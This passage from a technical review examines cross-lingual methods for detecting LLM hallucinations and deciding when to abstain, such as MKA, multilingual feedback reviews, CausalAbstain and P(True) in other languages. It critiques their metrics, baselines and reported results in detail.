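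Rowen also needs a model that is competent in both languages. Ding and colleagues tested three open models from the Qwen series and left out the Llama series because its Chinese was weaker. The Qwen models came close to the scores that earlier methods reached with GPT-3.5.

### How MKA works

Multilingual Knowledge Abstention (MKA) uses disagreement between a model's answers in different languages to decide when the system should decline to answer. In an example from the project's original plan, a user asks in Chinese where the 2048 Olympics will take place. The model answers Beijing in Chinese, New York in English, and Madrid in Spanish. Nobody has chosen a host for 2048, so all three answers are fabrications. Because they disagree, the system replies that it doesn't know.

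Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, turned this idea into a procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. A machine translation system, NLLB-200, translates the question and its options from the source language into six comparison languages.
2. The model answers in each of the six languages.
3. NLLB-200 translates the answers back into the source language.
4. MKA selects the answer that is most similar, on average, to all the answers.
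5. It computes a confidence score from the similarity between the selected answer and the other five.
6. If the confidence is below a cutoff, the system abstains. Otherwise it gives the selected answer.

The selection in step 4 represents each answer i as a vector vᵢ, which records the short sequences of characters that the answer contains. MKA then picks the answer s with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

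s = argmaxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

This favours answers with similar spelling. For the confidence score, MKA switches to embeddings e, which represent meaning:

confidence = (1/(n − 1)) Σ wᵢ cos(eₛ, eᵢ)

The sum runs over the other answers. The weight wᵢ is 1.5 if the similarity is above 0.8, and 1 otherwise. Duwal reasons that a few very similar answers should count for more than many loosely similar ones.

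An example in the paper shows the calculation at work. The question asks which part of the brain is least developed at birth, and the right option is the cortex. The model answered "cortex" in all six languages. After translation back into English, the German, Chinese and Portuguese answers had a similarity of 1.000 to the selected answer, "the cortex". The French answer came back as "[Cortex] What is it?", with a similarity of 0.496, and the Spanish "corteza" came back as "crust", with 0.185. The formula gives

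(1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.496 + 0.185) / 5 ≈ 1.04

The paper lists the confidence as 1.000, so the program apparently caps it at 1. The system answered correctly because the bonus for near-identical answers outweighed the two damaged translations.

Unlike the check described earlier, MKA prompts the model in the source language only if that language is one of the six. A user who asks in Bengali gets an answer that the model produced in other languages, such as English or German. This can improve the answer itself, in addition to any benefit from abstaining.

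### MKA's results

Duwal tested five open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on a multilingual version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The test used 200 questions in each of six source languages. Duwal also tried three groups of comparison languages: high-resource languages such as English, German and Chinese, mid-resource languages such as Hindi and Greek, and low-resource languages such as Telugu and Zulu.

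The results use a measure called effective accuracy. It adds the share of questions that the system answers correctly to the share on which it abstains when its answer would have been wrong, then multiplies the sum by coverage:

effective accuracy = (correct answers + correct abstentions) / total × coverage

The multiplication stops a system from scoring well by abstaining on nearly everything. A model without MKA always answers, so its effective accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. The table shows the best result for each source language.

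| Source language | Best without MKA | Best with MKA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.420 (Gemma 2 27B) | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 (Aya Expanse 8B, Gemma 2 27B) | 0.528 (Gemma 2 27B) | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 0.285 (Aya Expanse 8B) | 0.342 (Aya Expanse 8B) | +20.1% |
| English | 0.620 (Gemma 2 27B) | 0.716 (Gemma 2 27B) | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 0.515 (Aya Expanse 8B) | 0.455 (Gemma 2 27B) | −11.6% |
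| Yoruba | 0.390 (Aya Expanse 8B) | 0.294 (Aya Expanse 8B) | −24.6% |

Duwal concludes that the pipeline generally helps when good machine translation is available, and suggests that poor translation caused the loss in Yoruba.

The comparison favours MKA because each figure with MKA is the best of 15 combinations of model and language group, while each figure without it is the best of only five models. Random variation of about three percentage points is normal with 200 questions per language, so the highest of 15 results tends to be a lucky one. Duwal also chose each model's confidence cutoff by trying 50 values on the evaluation questions themselves and keeping the one with the highest average score.

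For Bengali and Japanese, the best results with and without MKA come from different models, so comparing them obscures MKA's effect in either language. On Bengali, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 0.245 to at most 0.375, a gain of 53%, and Gemma 2 27B improved from 0.155 to 0.420, a gain of 171%. On Japanese, Gemma 2 27B barely changed, while Aya Expanse 8B fell from 0.515 to at most 0.358.

### How much abstention alone could explain

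Effective accuracy is also a poor measure of error detection, because it gives a perfect detector the same score as no detector. A model that answers 62% of questions correctly scores 0.62 if it never abstains. If a perfect detector makes it abstain on exactly the 38% it would get wrong, every decision is correct, but coverage falls to 62% and the score is still 0.62.

For an inaccurate model, on the other hand, it rewards abstention that uses no information. Suppose the model would answer a share p of the questions correctly, and the system answers a randomly chosen share c and abstains on the rest. Then

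effective accuracy = c × [cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

If the accuracy p is below 1/3, abstaining at random on some questions raises this score, and the best share of questions to answer is c = (1 − p) / (2 − 4p). The best Bengali model without MKA had p = 0.245, which gives c = 0.74. Abstaining at random on 26% of the questions would raise its score from 0.245 to 0.279, a gain of 14% without any knowledge of which answers are wrong. Gemma 2 27B, which produced the best Bengali result with MKA, had an accuracy of 0.155 without it. Random abstention on 39% of the questions would raise its score to 0.259, a gain of 67%.

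Random abstention could only lower the score in English, where the best model's accuracy was 0.62, so it doesn't explain the 15.5% gain there. It also doesn't explain most of the gain in Bengali, since 0.420 is still 50% higher than 0.279.

Better detection is not enough either. If the system knew exactly which of its answers were wrong, it would get the highest effective accuracy by answering every question it had right, plus some that it had wrong to increase coverage. The resulting maximum is

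((1 + p) / 2)²

Starting from the best results without MKA, abstention alone could raise the score to at most 0.388 for Bengali, 0.515 for Indonesian and 0.656 for English. MKA scored higher in all three languages. For MKA to reach 0.716 in English, the answers it selected must have been right at least 69% of the time even with perfect abstention, compared with 62% without MKA. Only the Swahili gain is small enough for abstention alone to explain.

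So MKA's selected answers were either more accurate than the original ones or more likely to pass the grading. Both seem plausible. Choosing the most central of six answers resembles a majority vote, which often improves accuracy. Because translation into the source language changes wording, the grading compared embeddings and accepted an answer if its similarity to the correct option was above 0.85, so a right answer with a few added words could fail.

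The Bengali scores are some evidence of a grading problem. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, but the five models scored between 5.5% and 24.5% without MKA. The highest score is consistent with guessing, but the lowest, 11 correct answers out of 200, is far below it. This suggests that the models often replied in a form that the grading rejected. A gain over such a baseline is weak evidence of better knowledge or detection.

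The results with different comparison languages also suggest that the Bengali gain did not come mainly from knowledge the model could recall in English or German. When Gemma 2 27B answered English questions, it scored 0.716 with the high-resource group but only 0.479 with the low-resource group, which is worse than without MKA. On Bengali questions, the three groups gave 0.397, 0.403 and 0.420, with the low-resource group highest. If recall in English or German were the main source of the gain, the high-resource group should have had a clear lead. Some low-resource languages in the study, such as Maithili and Bhojpuri, are related to Bengali, which may have made translation easier and partly offset their disadvantage.

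A fairer test would compare MKA with agreement among repeated answers in the source language, at the same coverage. The project's original plan included such a baseline and a separate set of questions for tuning the cutoff, but the finished paper has neither. The plan appears in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which researchers carried out ideas from people and from language models, and reviewers scored the resulting papers. MKA averaged 5.8 out of 10 for effectiveness, 5.4 for soundness and 4.0 overall. In the scoring guide, an overall score of 4 means rejection at major AI conferences.

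### From flagging answers to choosing them

Later systems mostly use the other languages to choose an answer rather than to flag a possible hallucination. This requires knowing which language to trust, and a model's uncertainty may not help. *1+1>2* (2024) tried to predict the best language from the entropy and perplexity of the question and response in each language. With responses from Llama 2 7B, classifiers trained on these statistics were right at most 60% of the time, which the paper describes as equivalent to guessing.

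Another option is to take a vote, as Diskind and colleagues do in one of their methods for recovering facts that a model can recall in only some languages. But *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that voting does not improve as the number of languages grows. More languages make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the right answer often appears in only a few languages and is outvoted. Voting across the best possible combination of languages did about as well as or better than voting over paraphrases or repetitions in one language, but voting across a random combination did worse than both. Using language models to judge the answers didn't solve the problem, because they tended to choose answers in high-resource languages even when those were wrong.

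*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) reports better results with a more restricted vote. When choosing an answer in one language, the system can count how often the same answer occurs in two other languages, but it can select only an answer that the model also gave in the original language. The test used 250 mathematics problems per language, with eight answers to each, and compared this method with a majority vote in the original language alone. That comparison is closer to the baseline missing from MKA.

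| Model | Same-language vote | Vote with two other languages | English–Japanese gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 89.5% | 17.2 → 12.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 86.7% | 23.6 → 10.4 points |

Most of the improvement was in Japanese. The cross-lingual vote also has more samples, because it uses answers in three languages instead of one, but according to the paper's analysis, the corrected answers came from the other languages and not from sampling within a language. Among the results from later systems, these are the clearest sign that answers in other languages can contain information that repeated sampling in one language misses. They are limited to mathematics, where answers are numbers and easy to match, and they measure how well the vote chooses an answer, not how well it detects a wrong one.

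A method can also combine the languages before the model answers. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) puts several translations of a question into one prompt and asks for a single response. To avoid giving the model the original question as a hint, the method leaves out translations in the original's script. The method improved a score that combines accuracy in the original and the tested language by 8–13% for Gemini and GPT models and by 50% for a DeepSeek model. It doesn't require generating and matching many answers. But a single response leaves no disagreement to measure, so the method can't warn a user that an answer is doubtful.

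Two projects go further and train models to agree across languages. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) measured agreement on mathematics problems by sampling 32 answers per problem in each language from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Training greatly increased agreement within and between languages, though agreement within a language remained higher. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and trains the model to prefer the most common answer across languages over any other. It discarded between 76 and 141 of the 1,394 training questions, depending on the model, because there was no consensus.

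The most common answer can still be wrong, and this kind of training would then teach the model to repeat the error in every language, so systems such as Rowen and MKA would no longer flag it.

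## Checking one answer through other languages

Rowen and MKA collect new answers in several languages and measure how well they agree. Other methods keep the answer the user is about to receive and have the model assess it in other languages. This avoids a weakness of Rowen, whose score leaves out the first answer, and removes the need to match answers across languages. But the model must judge well in the other language, and small models often judge poorly outside English.

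### Reviews in related languages

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, have a model review its own answer in three steps:

1. The model answers the question in the user's language.
2. The same model writes three reviews of that answer, each a paragraph on whether it is correct, in three related languages.
3. The model reads the question, the answer and the reviews, then judges the answer true or false. If the verdict is false, the system abstains.

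The researchers choose the review languages with a database that compares languages by grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. It gives sensible choices for Bengali (Hindi, Telugu and Nepali), but for Chinese it gives Arabic, Slovak and Danish, so the review languages for some languages are barely related to them.

One Chinese question in the paper is about delegates to a presidential nominating convention. The model chose the option that delegates generally have little interest in politics. The Danish review noted that delegates often know more about politics than most people. The Arabic review went off topic to discuss voters' feelings, and the Slovak one was barely coherent. The model judged its answer false and correctly abstained.

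The experiments used GPT-4, ChatGPT and the open multilingual model Aya-13B, all now several generations old. Feng and colleagues scored each system by abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which it either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. They also tested reviews in the question's own language, in English and in randomly chosen languages, to separate the effect of extra languages from that of extra reviews. The table shows the results on machine-translated versions of MMLU, averaged over seven low-resource and eight high-resource languages.

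| Language of the reviews | Aya, low-resource | GPT-4, low-resource | Aya, high-resource | GPT-4, high-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | .551 | .613 | .512 | .728 |
| English | .599 | .617 | .611 | .789 |
| Random languages | .583 | .631 | .540 | .698 |
| Related languages | .635 | .678 | .631 | .785 |

In low-resource languages, related-language reviews scored 8.4 points higher than own-language reviews with Aya and 6.5 points higher with GPT-4. Some of that gain may only reflect how badly the models write in languages such as Kannada. But both models write English well, and related-language reviews still scored higher than English reviews, by 3.6 points with Aya and 6.1 points with GPT-4.

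In high-resource languages, related-language reviews beat English reviews by 2 points with Aya, while GPT-4 did slightly better with English reviews. Neither difference means much, because repeating the related-language procedure three times gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points in these languages. Methods without reviews also did well in high-resource languages. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, GPT-4 scored .759 with a threshold on the consistency of repeated answers and .722 with related-language reviews.

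The random-language control is less stable than it appears in the table, which uses three reviews. With Aya, its low-resource score was .469 with one review, .496 with two, .583 with three and .500 with four or five. If the true value is nearer .50, adding arbitrary languages did not help Aya, and the choice of languages mattered more than having several.

Researchers used ChatGPT to test whether the content of the reviews matters or only the language in which the model reads them. They translated the same reviews into the different related languages. Abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was .373, compared with .443 when the model wrote new reviews in each language. New reviews therefore seem to contribute different content, although translation errors could explain part of the gap.

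Choosing review languages by shared culture raised ChatGPT's score on low-resource languages further, from .443 to .532. Feng and colleagues conclude that culture is a driving factor in abstention, but the gain could come from better reviews instead. For Tamil and Kannada, for example, the cultural grouping selects Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, while the default selects mostly other low-resource languages of India. Arabic and Hindi have more training text than any of those low-resource languages, so their reviews may be better.

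### What conflicting reviews add

The reviews can also disagree, which is another form of cross-lingual disagreement. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate each set of three reviews into English and classify it as similar, complementary, conflicting or unrelated. Using related languages produced 24.7% more conflicting sets than the other settings, while reviews in a single language were much more often redundant. Abstain accuracy was highest where the reviews conflicted.

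That result fits the idea that disagreement between languages helps identify doubtful answers. The evidence is indirect, though, because the system doesn't automatically abstain when reviews conflict. The model reads all the reviews before judging the answer, and the conflicting cases may simply have been questions on which abstaining was usually right. A direct test would measure how often the original answer was wrong for each type of review set.

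The model's decision about whether to give the user an answer also varies between runs. When the researchers generated new reviews three times with a higher randomness setting, the model made the same decision all three times on 71% to 84% of MMLU questions, depending on the language.

### How well the reviews detect errors

Abstain accuracy can be misleading for inaccurate models, because declining every question earns a score equal to the model's error rate. On low-resource MMLU, a baseline in which Aya almost never abstained scored .337, so Aya's answers were right about 34% of the time. Declining every question would have scored about .66, higher than the .635 for related-language reviews. In high-resource languages, the same reasoning puts Aya's accuracy at about 41%, so declining every question would have scored about .59, lower than the .631 for the reviews.

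Two further scores in the paper make it possible to estimate how informative the low-resource verdicts were. Reliable accuracy, r, is the share of given answers that are right. Effective reliability, e, is the number of right answers given minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. Coverage is therefore

c = e / (2r − 1)

For Aya with related-language reviews, r = .447 and e = −.029, so the system answered about 27% of the questions. It declined roughly 77% of the wrong answers and 63% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. These estimates use averages over seven languages, but they suggest that most of the apparent gain came from declining often, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper doesn't give r and e for GPT-4, whose verdicts may have been better.

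The reviewer can be a different model from the one that answered. When GPT-4 answered and Aya wrote the reviews, abstain accuracy rose from .678 to .715 in low-resource languages but fell in high-resource ones. Aya was the weaker model overall, so the gain may come from its better command of low-resource languages or from the differences between its mistakes and GPT-4's.

### Deciding whether to use the reviews

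A bad review can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by comparing the model's verdicts with and without reviews. The model first judges its answer three times with no reviews. It then writes three reviews in each related language and gives a verdict after each review.

From the three direct verdicts, the method estimates a probability distribution D over true and false, and from the verdicts after reviews in language i, a distribution Dᵢ. It compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

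direct effect = JSD(D, D₀)

review effect in language i = JSD(Dᵢ, D)

D₀ is an even split between true and false. If the direct effect is at least as large as the review effect in every language, the system takes a majority vote over the direct verdicts. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote over the verdicts after reviews in all languages.

A simpler version uses reviews only in the question's own language. In one example, a Chinese mathematics question asked for the smallest possible value of b, and the model wrongly answered 6. Its direct verdicts on that answer were true, false and true, which gives a direct effect of .0034. After three Chinese reviews, the verdicts were false, false and true, with a review effect of .0137. Because the review effect was larger, the system used the review verdicts and abstained. One of the two reviews that rejected the answer was also wrong, giving 1 instead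 of the correct value, 11.

Under the published formulas, comparing the direct and review effects can't filter out bad reviews, because it can't change the decision. Suppose that most direct verdicts are true and that most verdicts after reviews in some language are false. The even split then lies between the two distributions, so the review effect must be larger than the direct effect, and the system uses the reviews. It ignores them only when no language has reversed the majority, and then a vote over all the reviewed verdicts would give the same result as the direct verdicts.

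The paper's test of a version that always uses the reviews partly confirms this. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, the two versions scored the same in six of eight languages. On MMLU, the version that always uses the reviews scored 2.3 points lower with Aya and 1.7 points lower with ChatGPT. The published rule could not produce those differences from the same verdicts, so they probably come from new samples or from code that differs from the description.

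CausalAbstain still improved on multilingual feedback in five of six settings, averaged over eight languages:

| Model and benchmark | Multilingual feedback | CausalAbstain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | .725 | .738 |
| GPT-4o, HellaSwag | .730 | .754 |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | .521 | .567 |
| ChatGPT, HellaSwag | .548 | .583 |
| Aya-13B, MMLU | .550 | .545 |
| Aya-13B, HellaSwag | .528 | .612 |

It also beat every other baseline in four of the six settings. Since the comparison step has no effect, the gains more likely come from having more reviews and from the vote, which keeps one misleading review from deciding the outcome. Reviews clearly helped, because direct verdicts without them scored only .685 with GPT-4o on MMLU.

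Adding other languages helped less. With GPT-4o, reviews in the question's own language scored .713 on MMLU and .749 on HellaSwag. Adding reviews in related languages raised the MMLU score by 2.5 points and the HellaSwag score by half a point, but tripled the number of reviews. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, three English reviews per question scored .588, slightly higher than the full multilingual system.

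Comparing related languages with random ones is fairer because the number of reviews stays the same. On HellaSwag, related languages beat random ones by 2.1 points with ChatGPT, 3.2 with GPT-4o and 4.2 with Aya. However, Sun, Zuo and colleagues used 100 held-out questions to pick the related languages for each question language, an advantage the random languages did not have.

The paper counts ten model calls per question for CausalAbstain and five for multilingual feedback. The answer and nine reviews with their verdicts already add up to ten calls, so the CausalAbstain count appears to leave out the three direct verdicts.

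### Back-translation and related checks

Several methods use translation in ways that look alike but test different things:

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What a mismatch may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a question through translation and ask again | The meaning of the question | The model's answer depends on wording or language |
| Translate a new answer back and compare it with the original | The language of the comparison | The two answers differ, or the translation changed one |
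| Translate one answer out and back | The answer itself | The translation changed its meaning |

Only the first two procedures involve a second answer from the model. Rowen uses the first. MKA uses the second, translating its answers back before comparing them. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also uses the second. It translates long answers from other languages into English, then checks how many of their claims the English answer supports and how many of the English answer's claims they support.

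Translating an answer into another language and back does not test whether it is true. If a model claims that the capital of Irion County is Albemarle, a competent translator will turn that sentence into Hindi and back without changing the town. But a round trip can show how much noise translation adds to a comparison. Gupta and colleagues translated a Llama model's English answers into ten languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Agreement ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish, where a perfect translation and a perfect comparison would give 1. A Japanese answer that scores 0.86 against an English one may therefore contain the same information.

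The BACKTRANS baseline in the study by Feng and colleagues translates the question into English, has the model decide there whether to abstain, and applies that decision in the original language. Despite its name, it involves no round-trip translation. With Aya on low-resource MMLU, it scored only .390 and, judging by the paper's other scores, let through about 89% of the answers. With GPT-4 it averaged .621, about the same as English reviews of the original answer but well below the .678 for related-language reviews.

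A decision made in English can mislead because it reflects the model's ability in English. BACKTRANS can approve a wrong Tamil answer if the model would have answered the same question correctly in English. Feng and colleagues found that abstentions overlapped in at least two languages 70.5% of the time within a group of three high-resource languages, but only 48.4% within a group of three low-resource ones. The decisions therefore transfer less well among low-resource languages, where users most need a reliable check.

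Back-translation can also help train a detector. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, train a small classifier, CCHD, to judge whether a document supports a claim. For each training example, they translate the document and claim into French and back to get a reworded pair. The classifier then learns under two constraints in addition to the usual training objective:

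J(ŷ, ŷₚ) ≤ ε₁ and CE(y, ŷₚ) ≤ ε₂

Here ŷ is the classifier's estimate for the original pair, ŷₚ is its estimate for the reworded pair, and y is the correct label. J measures the difference between the two estimates, and CE, the cross-entropy, measures the error on the reworded pair. The first constraint keeps the verdict the same when the wording changes, and the second keeps the verdict on the reworded pair correct. The training procedure increases the penalty for a constraint while the classifier violates it.

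On 11 factuality datasets, CCHD reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.73, compared with 78.47 for the best earlier detector. It scored 78.43 with only the agreement constraint and 77.38 with only the correctness constraint. The correctness-only score is barely above the 77.14 average of the best earlier system, excluding FactCC, built on the same base model, so adding reworded examples with their labels contributed little without requiring the verdicts to agree.

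The choice of language mattered about as much as the method. Chinese as the intermediate language gave 78.86 and Spanish 78.36, slightly below the best earlier detector. This is compatible with Rowen doing better with Chinese than with French, because Rowen needs a language in which the model may answer differently, while CCHD needs a translation that changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

CCHD checks a claim against a supplied document and doesn't translate anything after training. It can't tell whether an answer from the model's memory is true unless a search first finds a suitable document. It offers a way to make a verifier less sensitive to wording, and that sensitivity is a problem for models that judge their own answers.

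### The language of the verdict

A common way to have a model judge its own answer is a score called P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes the procedure: show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The confidence is

P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

where ℓ is the raw score the model gives each word and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

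*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this confidence depends on the language of the instruction. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model then judged every answer six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. The question and answer stayed the same, so any change in confidence came from the language of the instruction.

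Verifier languages can disagree about a correct answer as well as a wrong one. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London burned from 2 to 6 September 1666. P(True) was 1.00 with an English or French instruction, 0.18 with a Korean one, 0.03 with a Japanese one and close to zero with a Chinese or Hindi one. A system that rejected answers below 0.5 would have kept this answer with two of the instruction languages and rejected it with the other four. In another case, Aya Expanse 8B chose a wrong option in a biology question. Its confidence in that option was 0.002 with a French instruction, 0.68 with a Chinese one and at least 0.99 with the other four.

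The first case is extreme. Yeom and colleagues selected it because it had the widest range among 109 reviewed examples. On average, changing the instruction's language hardly affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, shifting AUROC by at most 0.02 on each benchmark. Expected calibration error changed by up to 0.04, and was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese. Calibration was poor overall, with average errors of 0.27 to 0.37.

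These shifts matter most for a system with a fixed cutoff, because a cutoff tuned with English instructions may reject too many or too few answers when the instructions are in Korean. They can also change how models rank against each other. On English questions with English answers, Llama-3.2-3B had the second-lowest calibration error of the ten models when the instruction was also in English, but ranked ninth on average when the instruction was in another language.

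Detection worked slightly better when the instruction was in the language the model had been told to answer in. On the free-text benchmarks, matching the languages raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 but did not reliably improve calibration. This slightly favours using a Hindi instruction for a single check of a Hindi answer. The study did not test whether combining verdicts from several languages would work better than using the best single language.

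Part of the effect may come from the labels. The researchers kept "True" and "False" in English because many translations span several tokens and the score uses only the first. A Hindi instruction to answer with an English word is an unusual prompt. P(True) is also sensitive to formatting unrelated to language. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, turning on the model's reasoning template when computing the score lowered AUROC from 0.862 to 0.572 for the same answers.

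Translating the statement can have a much larger effect than translating the instruction. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. AUROC was on average 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages, but for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters it fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Across the models, 15.7% of the claims judged correctly in English were judged wrongly in another language. When a small model rejects an answer in Arabic, the cause may be its weak Arabic rather than an error in the answer.

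Models that compare two answers have a similar problem. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four commercially accessible models pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of both. Moving from English to Chinese or mixed text reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of their preferences, and all four were most accurate in English. A cross-lingual check therefore needs a separate false-alarm rate for each verifier language, measured on answers known to be right.

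## When a model knows the answer in only some languages

Cross-lingual checks assume that a model that knows a fact can state it in any language. Access failures break this assumption, as when the Llama model could name the capital of Irion County in English but not in Hindi.

Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when it translated the question into English and answered it there, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it chose to work in Spanish. The English answer is a natural guess for an Argentine lawyer, and nothing about it reveals that the model could have answered correctly.

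Suppose a user asks this question in Spanish and the system checks the answer in English. The Spanish answer, La Plata, is right, but the English answer conflicts with it, so the check raises a false alarm. A system that declines to answer flagged questions would then withhold a correct answer. A system that takes a vote could do worse by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. If the model also answered Buenos Aires in French and German, that answer would win by three votes to one.

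### Right answers in other languages

Diskind and colleagues measured how often a model has the right answer in some other language. They used two question sets that together cover 17 languages. ECLeKTic covers 12 languages and asks about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of them, so a model probably learned each fact in that language. CLIKE covers 13 languages and asks about more general facts, which appear in Wikipedia in all 13. They used about 2,000 CLIKE subjects, which gave some 18,000 questions.

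The six models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main multilingual method, the model works through the question separately in each of a fixed set of languages and translates each answer back, and a majority vote decides the final answer. All six models did better on ECLeKTic when they worked in other languages. The table gives the paper's detailed results, which seem to come from a single model, judging by the size of their standard errors.

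| | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the question's language is right | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Majority vote across the fixed set is right | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| At least one language in the set is right | 86.3% | 79.3% |

On CLIKE, the right answer appeared in at least one language over 31 percentage points more often than the model gave it directly, but the vote gained only about 18 points. On ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues report a possible gain of over 44 points and an actual gain of about 21, using a different method in which the model made 13 attempts and chose a language for each. With the fixed set of languages, the vote gained only about 15 points on ECLeKTic.

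The researchers warn that the possible gains overstate what the model knows. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly, 13 independent attempts will include at least one right answer 49% of the time. Repeated attempts in the question's own language also increase the possible gains, so only part of them comes from changing the language. The gains from voting are more reliable, because a lucky guess in one language rarely wins a vote.

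The CLIKE results also show that access failures extend beyond obscure local facts. Direct answers were right 66.5% of the time in English but only 37.3% in Chinese and 39.3% in Japanese, although Wikipedia has the facts in all three languages. Some of these gaps might shrink in models that reason before answering. The researchers turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning greatly reduces recall failures.

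In one variant of the method, the model answered in several languages within a single response. Its answer stayed the same after the first change of language in 99% of cases. A detector therefore needs a separate call for each language, so that the model doesn't just repeat what it has already written.

### Choosing between conflicting answers

The majority vote failed more often on local facts. When at least one language had the right answer, the vote selected it 84% of the time on CLIKE and 67% on ECLeKTic. Access failure would produce this pattern, since the right answer starts in the minority when the model can recall it in only two or three languages.

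Diskind and colleagues therefore tried a minority-aware method, which can select an answer that only a few languages support. On ECLeKTic, it gained 16.0 points over direct answers, compared with 15.3 for majority voting. On CLIKE, it gained 17.4 points, slightly less than majority voting's 17.6. The pattern makes sense, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Even on ECLeKTic, the minority-aware method recovered very few of the right answers that the majority had outvoted.

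A minority answer could be a fact the model recalls in one language or a fabrication it produced in one, and counting votes doesn't show which. In the Stiglitz example, a system would need some reason to weight Spanish more heavily than English on a question about Argentina.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Methods that draw on several languages also make a model's final answers more consistent across languages. Some of that is a by-product of accuracy, because two right answers agree. Diskind and colleagues tested whether accuracy explains all of it. They sorted each pair of answers to the same question in two languages into one of three states: both right, one right, or both wrong. They then calculated how much agreement the new method would produce if agreement within each state stayed at its old rate:

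expected agreement = Σ P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s)

Here, s is the state, P_old(agree | s) is the share of pairs in that state that agreed under the old method, and P_new(s) is the share of pairs in that state under the new one. Suppose pairs agreed under the old method 95% of the time when both answers were right, 5% when one was right and 30% when both were wrong. If the new method puts 60%, 20% and 20% of pairs in these states, the expected agreement is 0.57 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.64, or 64%. Greater accuracy alone can't explain agreement above that level.

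With direct answers, 49.8% of pairs agreed. With the fixed set of languages, 74.1% agreed, compared with an expected 68.1%. Accuracy therefore explains about 18 points of the increase and leaves 6 unexplained. In two statistical tests that control for the three states, the extra agreement was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Diskind and colleagues treat this extra agreement as a benefit because users get the same answer whichever language they use, but it is probably a drawback for error detection. Right answers should nearly always agree with each other already and almost never agree with wrong ones, so most of the extra agreement must come from pairs of wrong answers that now match. The method makes this likely because it consults the same languages whether the user asks in Japanese or English, so similar votes decide both answers. A detector should compare the separate answers before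 a vote combines them.

### Where recall fails inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) used this technique on LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters and BLOOM with 560 million. Its test set, KLAR, contains 2,619 facts in 17 languages. LLaMA2 supports 12 of those languages and BLOOM supports 7.

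Researchers found that both models recall a fact in three stages. The middle layers first identify the kind of fact requested, then find the answer in a form largely independent of the question's language. The last layers turn that answer into the required language. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 favoured the English word "Ottawa" in its middle layers but then wrote the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, when the models answered wrongly, the right answer rose through the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it near the end.

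To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple linear function, fitted on 25 correctly answered examples for each type of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. Some correct answers were therefore present in the model but lost in the last layers. But the replacement removed only about one in six of the errors, so the last layers may not cause most of them. Both models are also old and small, and *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) reports incorrect reference answers and translation errors in KLAR.

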